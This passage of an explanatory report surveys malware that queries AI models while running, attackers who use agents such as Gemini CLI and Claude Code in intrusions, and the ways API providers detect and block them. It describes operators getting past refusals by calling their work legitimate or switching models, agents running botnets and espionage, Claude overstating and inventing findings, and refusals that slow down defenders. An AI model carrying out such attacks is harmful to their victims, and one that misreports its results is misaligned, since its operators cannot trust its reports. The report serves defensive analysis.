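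According to TechSpot, CLOSEDQUORUM has no built-in way to receive commands from a person once it is running. An attacker therefore can't correct a poor decision the malware makes. The developer also inserts the API keys while building the program, so an attacker probably couldn't replace revoked keys remotely, whereas PromptSpy's operators can.

### What analysts can learn by reading the code

Talos studied CLOSEDQUORUM through static analysis, examining the program without running it. This is a good way to establish the program's design because the code contains the list of providers, the menu, the rule for ties and the response to failure, and another analyst with the same file can check them.

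Static analysis can also provide evidence of intent, such as functions for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, which are hard to explain innocently. Talos found development builds that included a step for adding real API keys, so the developer had a way to make a working version. Talos also followed traces in the file to posts dating back to 2025 on forums about carding, the trade in stolen payment-card details, but could not determine who had created the malware.

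Analysts can misjudge intent from code alone, as ESET did when it mistook PromptLock for criminal ransomware. The link to carding forums makes the same mistake less likely with CLOSEDQUORUM, though a criminal can also build a prototype and never use it.

Static analysis cannot show whether the attack would succeed, because the file contains the question sent to the model and the possible answers, but not which one the model would give. Running a working copy on an isolated computer would show this, but only for the models available that day.

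Talos could not run this test on the public version because its API keys are placeholders. The malware was probably meant to deliver stolen data through Discord, a messaging service, but the Discord address is also a placeholder. CLOSEDQUORUM could be a tool whose users add their own keys, or it could be a demonstration. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed it against real victims.

A sample also can't show the scale of an attack, because one file may be on no victims' computers or on thousands. Many of the 405 AI-related samples Unit 42 collected were research programs with settings that made them useless to criminals, such as a ransom address from which nobody could recover the money. Counting these would greatly overstate the threat they pose. Security teams had also uploaded known samples repeatedly to test their own defences. But a single file, the fake recipe app, appeared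 at more than 50 organisations, so counting it as one sample would understate its threat.

### Is this malware still nascent?

In September 2025, SentinelOne described malware that uses models while running as "limited and largely experimental", according to TechRadar. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group called this use of models "nascent" but expected it to increase. Analysts have found several more samples since then, but the evidence of real use on computers has hardly changed.

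| Sample | What it asks a model for | What people decided in advance or during the attack | Evidence of use in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Nothing | Every order | Confirmed in an espionage case |
| Akamai's sample | Apparently nothing | The available commands, and probably when to use them | No published victims |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of its own code | What the code does | None; still in development in 2025 |
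| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start more malware | What that code should do and when to run it | None; probably a proof of concept |
| MalTerminal | Ransomware or a reverse shell | Which of the two to create | None |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands | Which information and files to collect | Confirmed against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for secrets | The goal and the upload method | Reported by Google |
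| CLOSEDQUORUM | The next action | The menu and the code for each action | None confirmed |

Analysts have seen only two malware families, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, use a model in real attacks, and Google's 2025 report included both. Google also listed a third family with AI features, FRUITSHELL, as in real use, but its prompts are meant to mislead defenders' AI tools and do not direct the malware. HONESTCUE and CLOSEDQUORUM came to light later, and neither has a confirmed victim.

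Fetterman told Wired that when he learned about LAMEHUG, he expected a boom in AI-enabled malware. About a year later, he had found only around nine named families, some of them research prototypes. Talos's CAIRN toolkit, which searches for traces of AI in malware, has since helped him find about 20 more examples. Unit 42's collection is much larger, but it relies on a very broad definition that included cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names.

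"Nascent" is still a fair description of computer malware that uses a model while running. It fits phone malware less well, because RatHat's control panels suggest that criminals are using it on a substantial scale. In Google's 2025 examples, models mostly wrote code and commands for tasks that the developers had specified. The newer PromptSpy and CLOSEDQUORUM use a model to choose an action, as Google expected when it described the earlier malware as a step towards greater autonomy. There is still no evidence that letting a model choose makes attacks more successful.

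Sample counts may also miss some of the uses of AI that are most useful to attackers. CAIRN and SentinelOne's searches look for traces such as prompts and API keys, but an implant that gets its orders from a model on the attacker's server may contain neither. Matt Olney, who directs threat intelligence at Talos, told Wired that attackers can now run more campaigns because they have a "very intelligent box in the backend". That is compatible with Fetterman's low count, since an attacker can use a model to run an operation while leaving ordinary malware on the victim's computer.

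## Attackers' use of AI agents in live operations

An AI agent is a model connected to software that runs its commands and returns the results, so it can work through a task in a decision loop. An attacker can run an agent on their own computer and direct other machines from there. The attacker then needs only ordinary malware on the victims' devices, or a stolen password. This is not model-directed malware in the strict sense, because no software on the victim's device queries a model for instructions. But attackers have handed over the most decisions in this kind of operation, and agents often keep a record of their work.

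### Prompt logs that attackers left behind

Programming agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI leave a log of the user's instructions on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses a large collection of attackers' logs, along with the instruction files and programs kept beside them. Talos does not explain how it got them. The notes to an episode of the Talos podcast, Beers with Talos, mention "accidental infrastructure leaks", so some attackers may have left their own servers open.

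One operator wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic from many devices at once. The operator seemed to know little about programming and left all the development to the model. Once the basic tool was ready, the operator complained that bots were not connecting properly, and later mentioned Android TVs. From then on, the model's responses included objections, but it had already supplied the main functions. Talos concluded that the operator seemed to already control nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

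In this case, the model wrote software. Nothing in Talos's account suggests that the model chose the televisions or sent them commands, and the logs do not prove that the operator ever used them to attack anyone.

Other operators delegated much more. One Chinese-speaking operator usually gave its agent only a goal, a password or a hint, and the agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to play recordings from live surveillance cameras without an account, but failed to take over a server. A Spanish-speaking operator had an agent probe a list of small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. In at least one case, the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds. Hephaestus, a toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents, could go from researching a victim to establishing lasting access with no human action in between.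 Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Operators usually got past refusals by describing the work as legitimate or by switching to a model with weaker safeguards.

Talos gives no overall figure for how much of the work was autonomous, and it would be hard to calculate one from the logs. Counting actions would exaggerate the agent's share, because a person can set a goal in one sentence and an agent may need hundreds of commands to pursue it, many of which fail. In another case, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords and never logged in.

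An AI log on a criminal's computer also isn't proof that AI committed the crime. A Turkish-speaking operator had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, and payment records confirm that the scheme made money. The operator also used AI to maintain servers and asked whether one AI could direct several others. But the conversations that Talos recovered contain no link between AI and the mining tools, and Talos found no evidence that the multi-AI setup ever worked.

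According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), skilled attackers gained the most from AI, while novices struggled to get beyond creating their tools. A French-speaking operator of middling skill used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords. The system's target list contained 9,180 servers, and the stolen files came from 54 of them, about 0.6%. Even at that low rate, 54 break-ins are a lot for an operator who Talos judged could not have done the original research.

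### A botnet run through Gemini CLI

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published in July 2026, draws on 200 session logs from one attacker, covering 19 March to 21 April 2026. The attacker, a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro", used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic.

On 23 March the operator decided to replace his C2 server because firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block its connections. At 12:42 he told Gemini to study the notes about the move. By 12:48 Gemini had set up the new server and fixed several connection errors. The title refers to these six minutes, but the infected computers had not yet reconnected. The operator came back from a break at 14:20, and at 15:12 Gemini found that the old and new servers were sharing the traffic. It told him to shut down the old one. He did, and at 15:22 all the infected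 computers were connected again. The move took two hours and 40 minutes, including the break.

Day-to-day control worked the same way. The operator asked in Russian which machines were online, or what interesting files a front-desk computer had. Gemini turned the question into commands, sent them through the C2 server and reported the results. A short script on each clinic computer checked the server for commands every five seconds but never contacted a model.

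The operator wrote 11% of the text in the logs, and Gemini wrote the other 89%. Trend Micro describes this as the operator doing "just 11% of the work himself", but an agent that explains each step will produce most of the text regardless of who makes the decisions. Trend Micro also says that Gemini wrote twelve times as many words as the operator, although 89 divided by 11 is only about eight. The timeline is better evidence of how they divided the work. The operator decided to move the server and switched off the old one, and Gemini worked out nearly everything in between.

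Gemini refused to build a program that would spread through a network by itself, and the attacker moved on to other tasks. In another session, he tried to get into a company with stolen passwords, but the conversation became so long that the model lost track.

The operator kept the instructions for the whole C2 system in three text files totalling about five kilobytes, which another criminal could easily copy. Trend Micro argues that takedowns lose much of their effect when an agent can rebuild a server in minutes. But a new server is of little use if the infected computers cannot find it. Trend Micro recommends blocking the attacker's network connections as well as removing the server.

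### Agents that use the victim's AI

Bandcampro used a commercial agent, but attackers can also use models that belong to other people. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar caught an agent trying to do this in the summer of 2026. They had set up a honeypot, or decoy target, that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent sent the decoy its full instructions for a model to carry out.

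The agent's instructions were to find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent had about 74 tools, including ones for finding more exposed models and managing botnets.

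At 6,000 tokens and three seconds per step, as in the earlier example, a full run would use 600 million tokens and take about three and a half days. This would cost the owner of the hijacked model $600 at $1 per million tokens.

Symantec's honeypot recorded the instructions but did not run them, so they show what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether it succeeded. The 100,000 steps are a limit, and an agent could reach it by repeating a failed command without breaking into anything. A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address to decode a script for installing mining software, apparently on camera servers. It did not carry out that request either. Symantec considers none of the techniques new, but thinks combining them in one agent lets less skilled attackers run a broad campaign.

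Other companies have also seen attackers connect agents to models that are not theirs. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes someone connecting OpenAI's Codex agent to one of its decoys in March 2026. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the requests with ones from their own copy of Codex. In June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model server to direct an automated hacking tool. This is probably still a small part of what attackers do with such models. Most of the more than 127,000 requests to Symantec's decoy were simpler, such as checks for exposed models or attempts to use stolen API keys.

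### Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic detected the best-known operation of this kind in mid-September 2025, when spies were using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

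A person began each attack by entering a target. The group's own software divided the attack into tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and tracked their progress. Claude ran standard security tools, read the results and chose what to try next. A person had to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on further systems, and the choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and carrying it out, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shorter times are paired with each other, and likewise the longer times, the person accounted for only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples.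 Anthropic's estimate must therefore measure something other than time or include stages that needed more human work. The share of work is a poor measure of control because a two-minute approval can decide whether an attack happens.

Anthropic also cites the speed of the attack, which reached several operations per second. That speed rules out a person typing each command, but ordinary scanning software is just as fast. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, offers better evidence that the model was making decisions. It reports that Claude changed its approach when it met systems it had not expected, and used passwords and keys from one system to reach others. It also reports that a person directed the final download of stolen data.

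Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which made the approval stages useful. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The report drew criticism. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes doubts about how autonomous the campaign was. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the objections that current agents were not capable of such an operation and that only a few of the dozens of attacks succeeded. The success rate is weak evidence against autonomy, because an autonomous agent can also fail and nobody knows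 how many of the same 30 targets a human team would have broken into.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont told CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf". Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing tools, and its claim of novelty is about who operated them. Beaumont also criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are the addresses, file names and other traces of an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Outsiders also had little way to check Anthropic's account of the division of labour.

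### Espionage and extortion in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and makers of drone components. The group used AI to prepare phishing attacks, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its operators intervened mostly to revise its AI agents' instructions.

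GTG-20006's malware included implants for Windows and Android. If a security product detected an implant, an agent changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. This is a stronger case of AI helping malware escape detection than any sample Unit 42 found on its customers' computers. Anthropic claims only that attackers could "in theory" outpace defenders this way.

Outsiders can check more of this case than of GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and in July 2026 Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, delivering malware through hijacked hotel Wi-Fi. That supports the account of the attacks, but only Anthropic could see what Claude contributed to them.

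The same report covers criminals, probably affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who steal companies' data and demand payment. One of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Across these cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a suspected Chinese state-linked attacker use two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework stored information about the targets so the agent could choose its next tool without an operator. Google describes scouting and a search for flaws but does not report a successful break-in.

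### Which attackers get caught

These cases overrepresent careless attackers, because Talos and Trend Micro learned about people who had let others obtain their logs. The logs may therefore make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are, although the operators of Hephaestus were evidently capable.

Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, and no model provider sees an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private server. Providers are also more likely to notice heavy use. The sustained activity of GTG-1002 eventually triggered its detection.

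Suppose 1,000 attackers use a provider's model, 900 for help with code and 100 to run agents in live attacks. If the provider catches 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, it catches 45 attackers who wanted code and 50 who ran agents. Those running agents then make up more than half of the attackers caught, although they are only a tenth of all the attackers.

Published case studies are also selective. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, and in most of them AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Guru and colleagues studied a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. About 80% used Claude Code, so most had an agent available but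 still used it mainly for preparation.

Even this group is selective, because the researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge better detection may explain some of the increase.

Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish alarming cases, since they sell protection against them. But they also miss some attacks that use agents, because an ordinary script on a victim's computer looks the same whether a person or an agent sends its commands. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can directly prove. The case studies are therefore good evidence that attackers can run agents in real operations, but we can't use them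 to estimate what proportion of attackers do.

### The operator's role

The table compares these operations with two implants that contact a model from the victim's device.

| Case | What people did | What the model decided | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSpy, on the phone | Controlled the phone remotely | Which gestures would lock the app in place | No confirmed victims |
| CLOSEDQUORUM, on the computer | Wrote the menu of actions in advance | Which action to take next | No confirmed victims |
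| Android TV operator | Described the tools and ran the botnet | How to write the tools | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 TVs |
| Gemini CLI botnet | Set goals and chose which machines to search | How to build, repair and operate the C2 server | Control of eight clinic computers |
| Symantec's agent | Wrote the goals and supplied the tools | Targets and methods, if it ran as instructed | Unknown |
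| GTG-1002 | Chose targets and approved the main stages | What to scan, how to break in and which data looked valuable | A handful of intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Chose targets and revised the agents' instructions | How to change malware that security products had detected | Data stolen from governments and companies |

The models in the implants had much less to decide than Claude did in GTG-1002's operation, where it planned and carried out hours of work with a person available to stop or correct it.

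An attacker can supervise an agent more easily when it runs on their own computer. When bandcampro's bots failed to reconnect, Gemini could request that he switch off the old server, whereas CLOSEDQUORUM has no operator available to step in. An operator can also check a doubtful result, add a tool or change to another model without touching the victim's device. The agent can be as large and slow as the attacker likes because it does not have to hide on that device.

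Much phone malware already sends the victim's screen to an operator and carries out the taps the operator sends back. An AI agent could replace the operator without any change to the malware, though none of these accounts describes an agent pressing buttons on a victim's phone.

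## What model API providers can detect and stop

Malware that depends on a hosted model has to send its requests to the company that runs the model. The company can refuse to answer, close the account or investigate the customer, but first it has to recognise the malware's requests among everyone else's.

### What a provider sees

Each request includes an API key, which identifies an account, and comes from a network address, which gives a rough location. The provider also has the text of the request, the answer and the time. It may have a phone number and payment details from sign-up. It can't see which program sent the request, whether the device's owner knows about it, or what the program does with the answer.

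The pattern depends on which machine contacts the model.

| | Implant contacts the model | Attacker's C2 server contacts the model | Attacker runs an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | One key on many devices | One key on one server | One or a few accounts |
| Network origin | Many home, office and mobile connections | One server | The attacker's own connection or a relay |
| Request text | Descriptions of strangers' devices | Descriptions of strangers' devices | Goals, commands and their results |
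| Timing | Short bursts, often soon after infection | Bursts from many victims, mixed together | Sessions that can last for hours |

A provider usually gets the most evidence from an agent's session, which contains the attacker's goal and the results of each command. Requests from an implant reveal much less, and those from a legitimate phone assistant can look very similar. If the assistant's developer builds one API key into the app, the provider receives screens from thousands of strangers' phones under that key.

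### Requests that look harmless

PromptSpy sends Gemini a list of the elements on a screen, and Gemini returns gestures and coordinates, which are not dangerous in themselves. Assistants for blind users routinely send the same kind of request.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this works only if the request looks harmful. In PromptSpy's case, the harm comes from facts outside the request. The phone's owner doesn't know what the app is, and a criminal is about to take control of the phone. Refusing to locate buttons would stop PromptSpy, but it would also stop every assistant that works through the screen.

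Requests for code can also look harmless on their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that HONESTCUE's prompt was "not malicious in its own right". The group adds that security questions are harmless from a student in a hacking competition but not from a spy.

Some malware sends requests that are easier for a model to refuse because their malicious purpose is obvious. PROMPTFLUX requests code for evading antivirus software, and CLOSEDQUORUM's instructions openly describe planning malware. Refusals therefore work best against developers who word their prompts carelessly.

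A provider has more evidence when it compares requests. A single request to lock an app in the list of recent apps is ordinary. If hundreds of phones sent that request in one week, always for an app with the same name and using an API key whose owner had never published an app, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

### Refusals and classifiers

Google lists three ways it limits misuse of Gemini: classifiers, protections inside the model, and disabling malicious accounts.

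Protections inside the model include refusals, which take effect immediately and can hinder even persistent attackers. UNC795, a hacking group based in China, used Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that this use triggered safety systems and that Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create prohibited tools.

Those attackers typed their own requests. A malware developer can test a prompt before release and change it until the model answers, so every copy sends wording that already works. The provider has a better chance of stopping these requests after it changes the model or its filters, because copies with a fixed prompt keep sending the old wording.

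Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to strengthen both Gemini and its classifiers. PROMPTFLUX always requests the newest stable release of its chosen Gemini model, so it keeps working when Google retires an old release, but its requests are also subject to any stricter training in the new one. PromptSpy always requests the same model, so stricter training in later models wouldn't affect it.

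A misuse classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers for signs of abuse. A provider can update it without retraining the model, so the classifier can protect old models too. It can also alert the provider's staff without alerting the customer.

The difficulty is that malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers who send a billion requests a day. A hundred of the customers are attackers, and each sends ten requests from malware. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 900 malicious requests and about a million innocent ones:

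900 / (900 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0009

Fewer than one in a thousand flagged requests would come from malware. Blocking all the flagged requests would annoy many customers, and the provider's staff could not read a million requests a day.

### Comparing requests across an account

The numbers look much better if the provider judges whole accounts. With the same error rates, it would flag 90 of the 100 attackers and about 1,000 of the other customers:

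90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 0.08

About one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to an attacker, and a team of reviewers could check 1,090 accounts. The error rates might also be lower, because an account contains evidence that a single request doesn't. For example, requests from a phone assistant's users serve many different purposes, while requests from every copy of PromptSpy serve the same one.

Google has already detected a different kind of misuse, distillation attacks, by looking at patterns. In these attacks, someone collects a model's answers to train another model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems recognised it in real time.

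Malware on phones may produce far less traffic. If PromptSpy needs ten requests to lock itself in place, it would have to infect 10,000 phones to send as many prompts as that campaign. But PromptSpy's general instructions are the same in every request, so the provider can search for that text once someone has captured a sample.

Long sessions with an agent are easier to judge than single requests. A request to list the computers on a network could come from any administrator. If the same session goes on to test stolen passwords and copy a database, the provider has much better evidence of an attack. Anthropic found GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, through sustained activity of this kind.

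### Rate limits, revocation and identity checks

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. If 1,000 infected phones each need ten requests a day and share a key with a daily limit of 1,000 requests, the limit covers only 100 of them. The attacker can get around this with keys from ten accounts. A legitimate assistant with 1,000 users would hit the same limit, so a provider can't set it very low for paying customers. Rate limits are more useful on free trials, where they force attackers to open many accounts.

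Revoking a key is a serious problem for malware with its key built in, such as PROMPTFLUX, because the attacker has to get a new copy of the malware onto each device. PromptSpy is less affected because its operators can send it a new key.

Revoking API keys hurts the malware's operators more the faster the provider finds each key. If the provider takes 24 hours to find a key and the operators need ten minutes to send a replacement, the malware has access to the model for 1,440 of every 1,450 minutes, or 99.3% of the time. If the provider also took ten minutes, the malware would have access half the time, and its operators would use up 72 keys a day instead of about one.

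Providers could find keys sooner by searching samples on VirusTotal, as SentinelOne did, and then revoke them. This would also protect developers who leave keys in their programs by mistake, since anyone who downloads such a file can use the key.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. A provider can require a phone number, a payment card or an identity document, and can refuse someone it has already banned. The checks don't stop attackers from using accounts stolen from people who have passed them. They also deter honest customers, particularly students and people without the right documents.

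A provider can also tie a key to a particular app. The phone's operating system checks that the app is genuine and produces a signed statement, which the provider or the app's own server verifies before the request goes through. Google's Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest already provide such statements. Malware that copied the key from a legitimate assistant couldn't produce the right statement, so it couldn't use the key.

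Many API customers send requests from ordinary servers, where there is no phone to verify the app. A provider can restrict these customers' keys to their own network addresses, so a key stolen from a company's server would fail on an infected phone. Neither app verification nor address restriction stops attackers who open their own account, because they decide where its key may work.

### How attackers keep their access

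Attackers can steal someone else's access to AI models. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Google report from September 2026 on the theft and resale of AI accounts. Infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other saved secrets, used to focus on web browsers. Some now also take the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. Cisco Talos notes that Anthropic has warned Claude users about infostealers, which usually arrive through unofficial downloads or malicious apps.

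Mitchell describes an intrusion in which the attacker used an exposed GitHub token to get into an organisation's cloud account, switched on the AI services there and tried to get a larger allowance of graphics processors. To the provider, this looks like an established customer using more of its products.

A stolen account's history can help the provider detect misuse. If a company has always sent invoices from one server and its key is suddenly used on hundreds of phones, the change is suspicious even if each request looks harmless. The company still needs its account, so the provider has to revoke the stolen key and help the company replace it rather than close the account.

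Attackers can also reach a provider's model through a reseller. A criminal service called Xanthorox claims to have its own independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relies on commercial APIs and open-source software. Its customers never open an account with the provider, so the provider's identity checks don't cover them. The provider sees only the reseller's traffic, which mixes requests from many criminals.

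Attackers also combine accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacking group linked to China using relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group tried to use a program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Pooling spreads requests over many accounts, so each account contains less evidence of misuse. Google recommends that providers look for the network infrastructure these relay services use. Some developers use the same software legitimately to work with several models, so relay use justifies a closer look but doesn't prove misuse.

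Underground demand for accounts with Gemini, Claude and some coding tools has risen sharply, and Mitchell reports that average prices more than doubled in 2026. Higher prices make each ban more expensive for attackers, but they don't show that bans are working, because demand alone could have raised prices. Buyers may also want the accounts mainly for writing code, which requires far more model use than having malware press a few buttons.

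### Four providers and one implant

An attacker who uses several providers has some protection if one of them closes an account. CLOSEDQUORUM can query up to four and needs only one usable answer. If each provider independently blocks it with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all four do is:

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

Even if each provider stopped the malware 80% of the time, it would keep access to at least one model 59% of the time. To cut it off from every model 95% of the time, each provider would need to block it about 98.7% of the time.

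The real figure for CLOSEDQUORUM may be higher than 41%, because the four models are unlikely to fail independently. If the providers always succeeded or failed together, they would stop it 80% of the time.

Sharing information could help much more. Suppose each provider has the same 80% chance of detecting the malware, and any provider that does so tells the others, which then block it too. The malware now keeps its access only if all four miss it:

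1 − 0.2^4 = 0.9984

This is the ideal case, and it depends on the other providers getting information they can act on. A revoked key doesn't help them, because each company issues its own keys. The malware's fixed instructions, a copy of the file or the address of the attacker's server would be more useful. The providers also have to act quickly, and a mistaken report could cause an innocent customer to lose four accounts at once.

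Companies already share some of this information. SesameOp's messages were encrypted, so OpenAI might have struggled to find its account if Microsoft had not found the malware first. Anthropic published traces of GTG-20006 that other companies can search for in their own records.

### What providers have done

When Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that Google has "disabled the assets" behind an attack, "assets" generally means the attackers' accounts and cloud projects. The table shows what several providers did and how the attackers could have responded.

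| Case | What the provider did | How the attackers could respond |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | OpenAI disabled the account and its key | Use another account until the Assistants API closed |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google disabled the assets and strengthened Gemini and its classifiers | Build new copies with a different key |
| PromptSpy | Google disabled the assets | Send a new key to infected phones, if a C2 server still worked |
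| GTG-1002 | Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days | Open new accounts or change models |

Google acted against PROMPTFLUX while the malware was still in development, so it may have prevented an unknown number of attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not report whether PromptSpy's developers came back with new accounts. In 2026, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The bans show that enforcement is routine, but not how many of the people behind the accounts stopped using AI.

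A provider can achieve more by investigating an attacker's account than by only banning it. An Iranian state-backed group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's C2 server and an encryption key. This information helped Google disrupt the wider campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. With malware such as PromptSpy, a provider could estimate how many phones the attackers control by counting the network addresses that use a given API key. The estimate would be rough, because mobile networks often share one address among many customers.

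Collecting this evidence takes time, and victims may lose money while the provider watches. In principle, the provider could limit the damage by sending the malware useless answers. PromptSpy, for example, accepts a reply that the task is impossible, so its operators might not immediately notice that the provider had found them.

### Hidden markers in documents

Some malware sends stolen documents to a model to find out which are valuable. In March 2026, the New York University team behind Ransomware 3.0 proposed a way for providers to recognise such documents. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* describes files with an identifier hidden in their text. An organisation leaves these files among its real ones, and a filter at the AI provider checks incoming text for the identifiers before it reaches the model. If the filter finds one, it can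 block the request and alert the organisation.

The identifier can go into an existing document through changes that a reader won't notice, such as different kinds of space, invisible characters, and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Alternatively, a small language model can write a decoy document. Wherever several words would fit, the identifier determines which one the model picks, and a filter with the same model can recover the identifier from those choices. The researchers also add invisible characters and lookalike letters to the decoys.

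They tested 100 documents of each type under increasingly severe treatment. The table shows how often the filter recovered the identifier.

| What happened to the text | Marked existing documents | Generated decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Standard clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

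False alarms were not a problem. The filter found no valid identifier in 100 ordinary documents, which the researchers checked with four decoding methods and two ways of verifying the result. One of these compares a 128-bit code with a list of ten million valid codes, so the chance of a random match is tiny:

10^7 / 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−32

An alarm still doesn't prove an attack, because an employee might paste a marked document into a chatbot to summarise it. The researchers want to detect this kind of pasting too, but a provider that automatically suspended the account could disrupt the company it was trying to protect.

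The team also tested the filter against ransomware similar to a prototype it had built earlier. A shared folder contained 288 files, of which ten looked sensitive and two carried markers. Without the filter, the ransomware completed all its stages, including encryption, in 177 seconds. The filter stopped it after 63 seconds when the markers were in existing documents and after 113 seconds when they were in generated decoys. In both cases, the filter acted when the ransomware first submitted a marked file, before any encryption.

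The researchers ran each version once, with a filter in front of a model on their own network. The result also depends on the ransomware choosing a marked file. If it had picked ten of the 288 files at random, the chance of including at least one of the two marked files would have been about 7%. These decoys had tempting names, such as "Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt", which made the ransomware much more likely to choose one.

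For a marker to work, the ransomware also has to send the file's contents to the model. In the earlier Ransomware 3.0 tests, the larger model often refused to read files but continued the attack. A marker would not have helped in those runs, because the model would never have received the text containing it. Nor would a marker catch PROMPTSTEAL, which copies documents to the attackers' server without sending them to a model. PromptSpy sends a model only the contents of the screen.

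Checking for invisible characters takes less than a thousandth of a second, so a provider could do it for every request. Reading the word choices in a generated decoy took about 0.19 seconds on the researchers' graphics card. At a billion requests a day, that would occupy about 2,200 such cards full time. The researchers suggest ending each check as soon as the filter finds a marker, but this would save little computing time because nearly all requests contain no marker. A company could run the filter on its own network with less computing power, but it would catch only requests that pass through that network.

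The proposal needs AI providers to cooperate, and attackers can avoid the filter by running a model privately. The filter could be useful against malware that reads documents through a commercial API, but it doesn't help with the harmless requests that phone malware sends.

### Privacy and stored requests

A provider has to keep some record of requests to compare them over days or weeks. A phone assistant's requests may contain private messages, bank balances and medical appointments. In the earlier example, reviewers would look through the accounts of about 1,000 innocent customers to find 90 attackers. Malware's requests also contain private information about its victims, who never agreed to send it to an AI company.

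Deleting requests quickly protects these people but makes investigations harder. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days and someone discovers the malware after 60, the provider can't identify the early victims. Some business customers also want contracts that forbid the provider to store their requests, which makes it much harder to monitor those accounts across a session.

A provider could recognise PromptSpy's general instructions without storing the full text or the contents of the victim's screen. Those instructions don't change, so storing a short code calculated from them would be enough. An exact code would stop matching if the attacker changed a single word. More flexible matching would still work after small changes, but the provider would have to keep more information and would probably flag more innocent customers.

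### When defenders are refused help

Stricter safeguards also slow down people who investigate attacks. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the time security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware operates.

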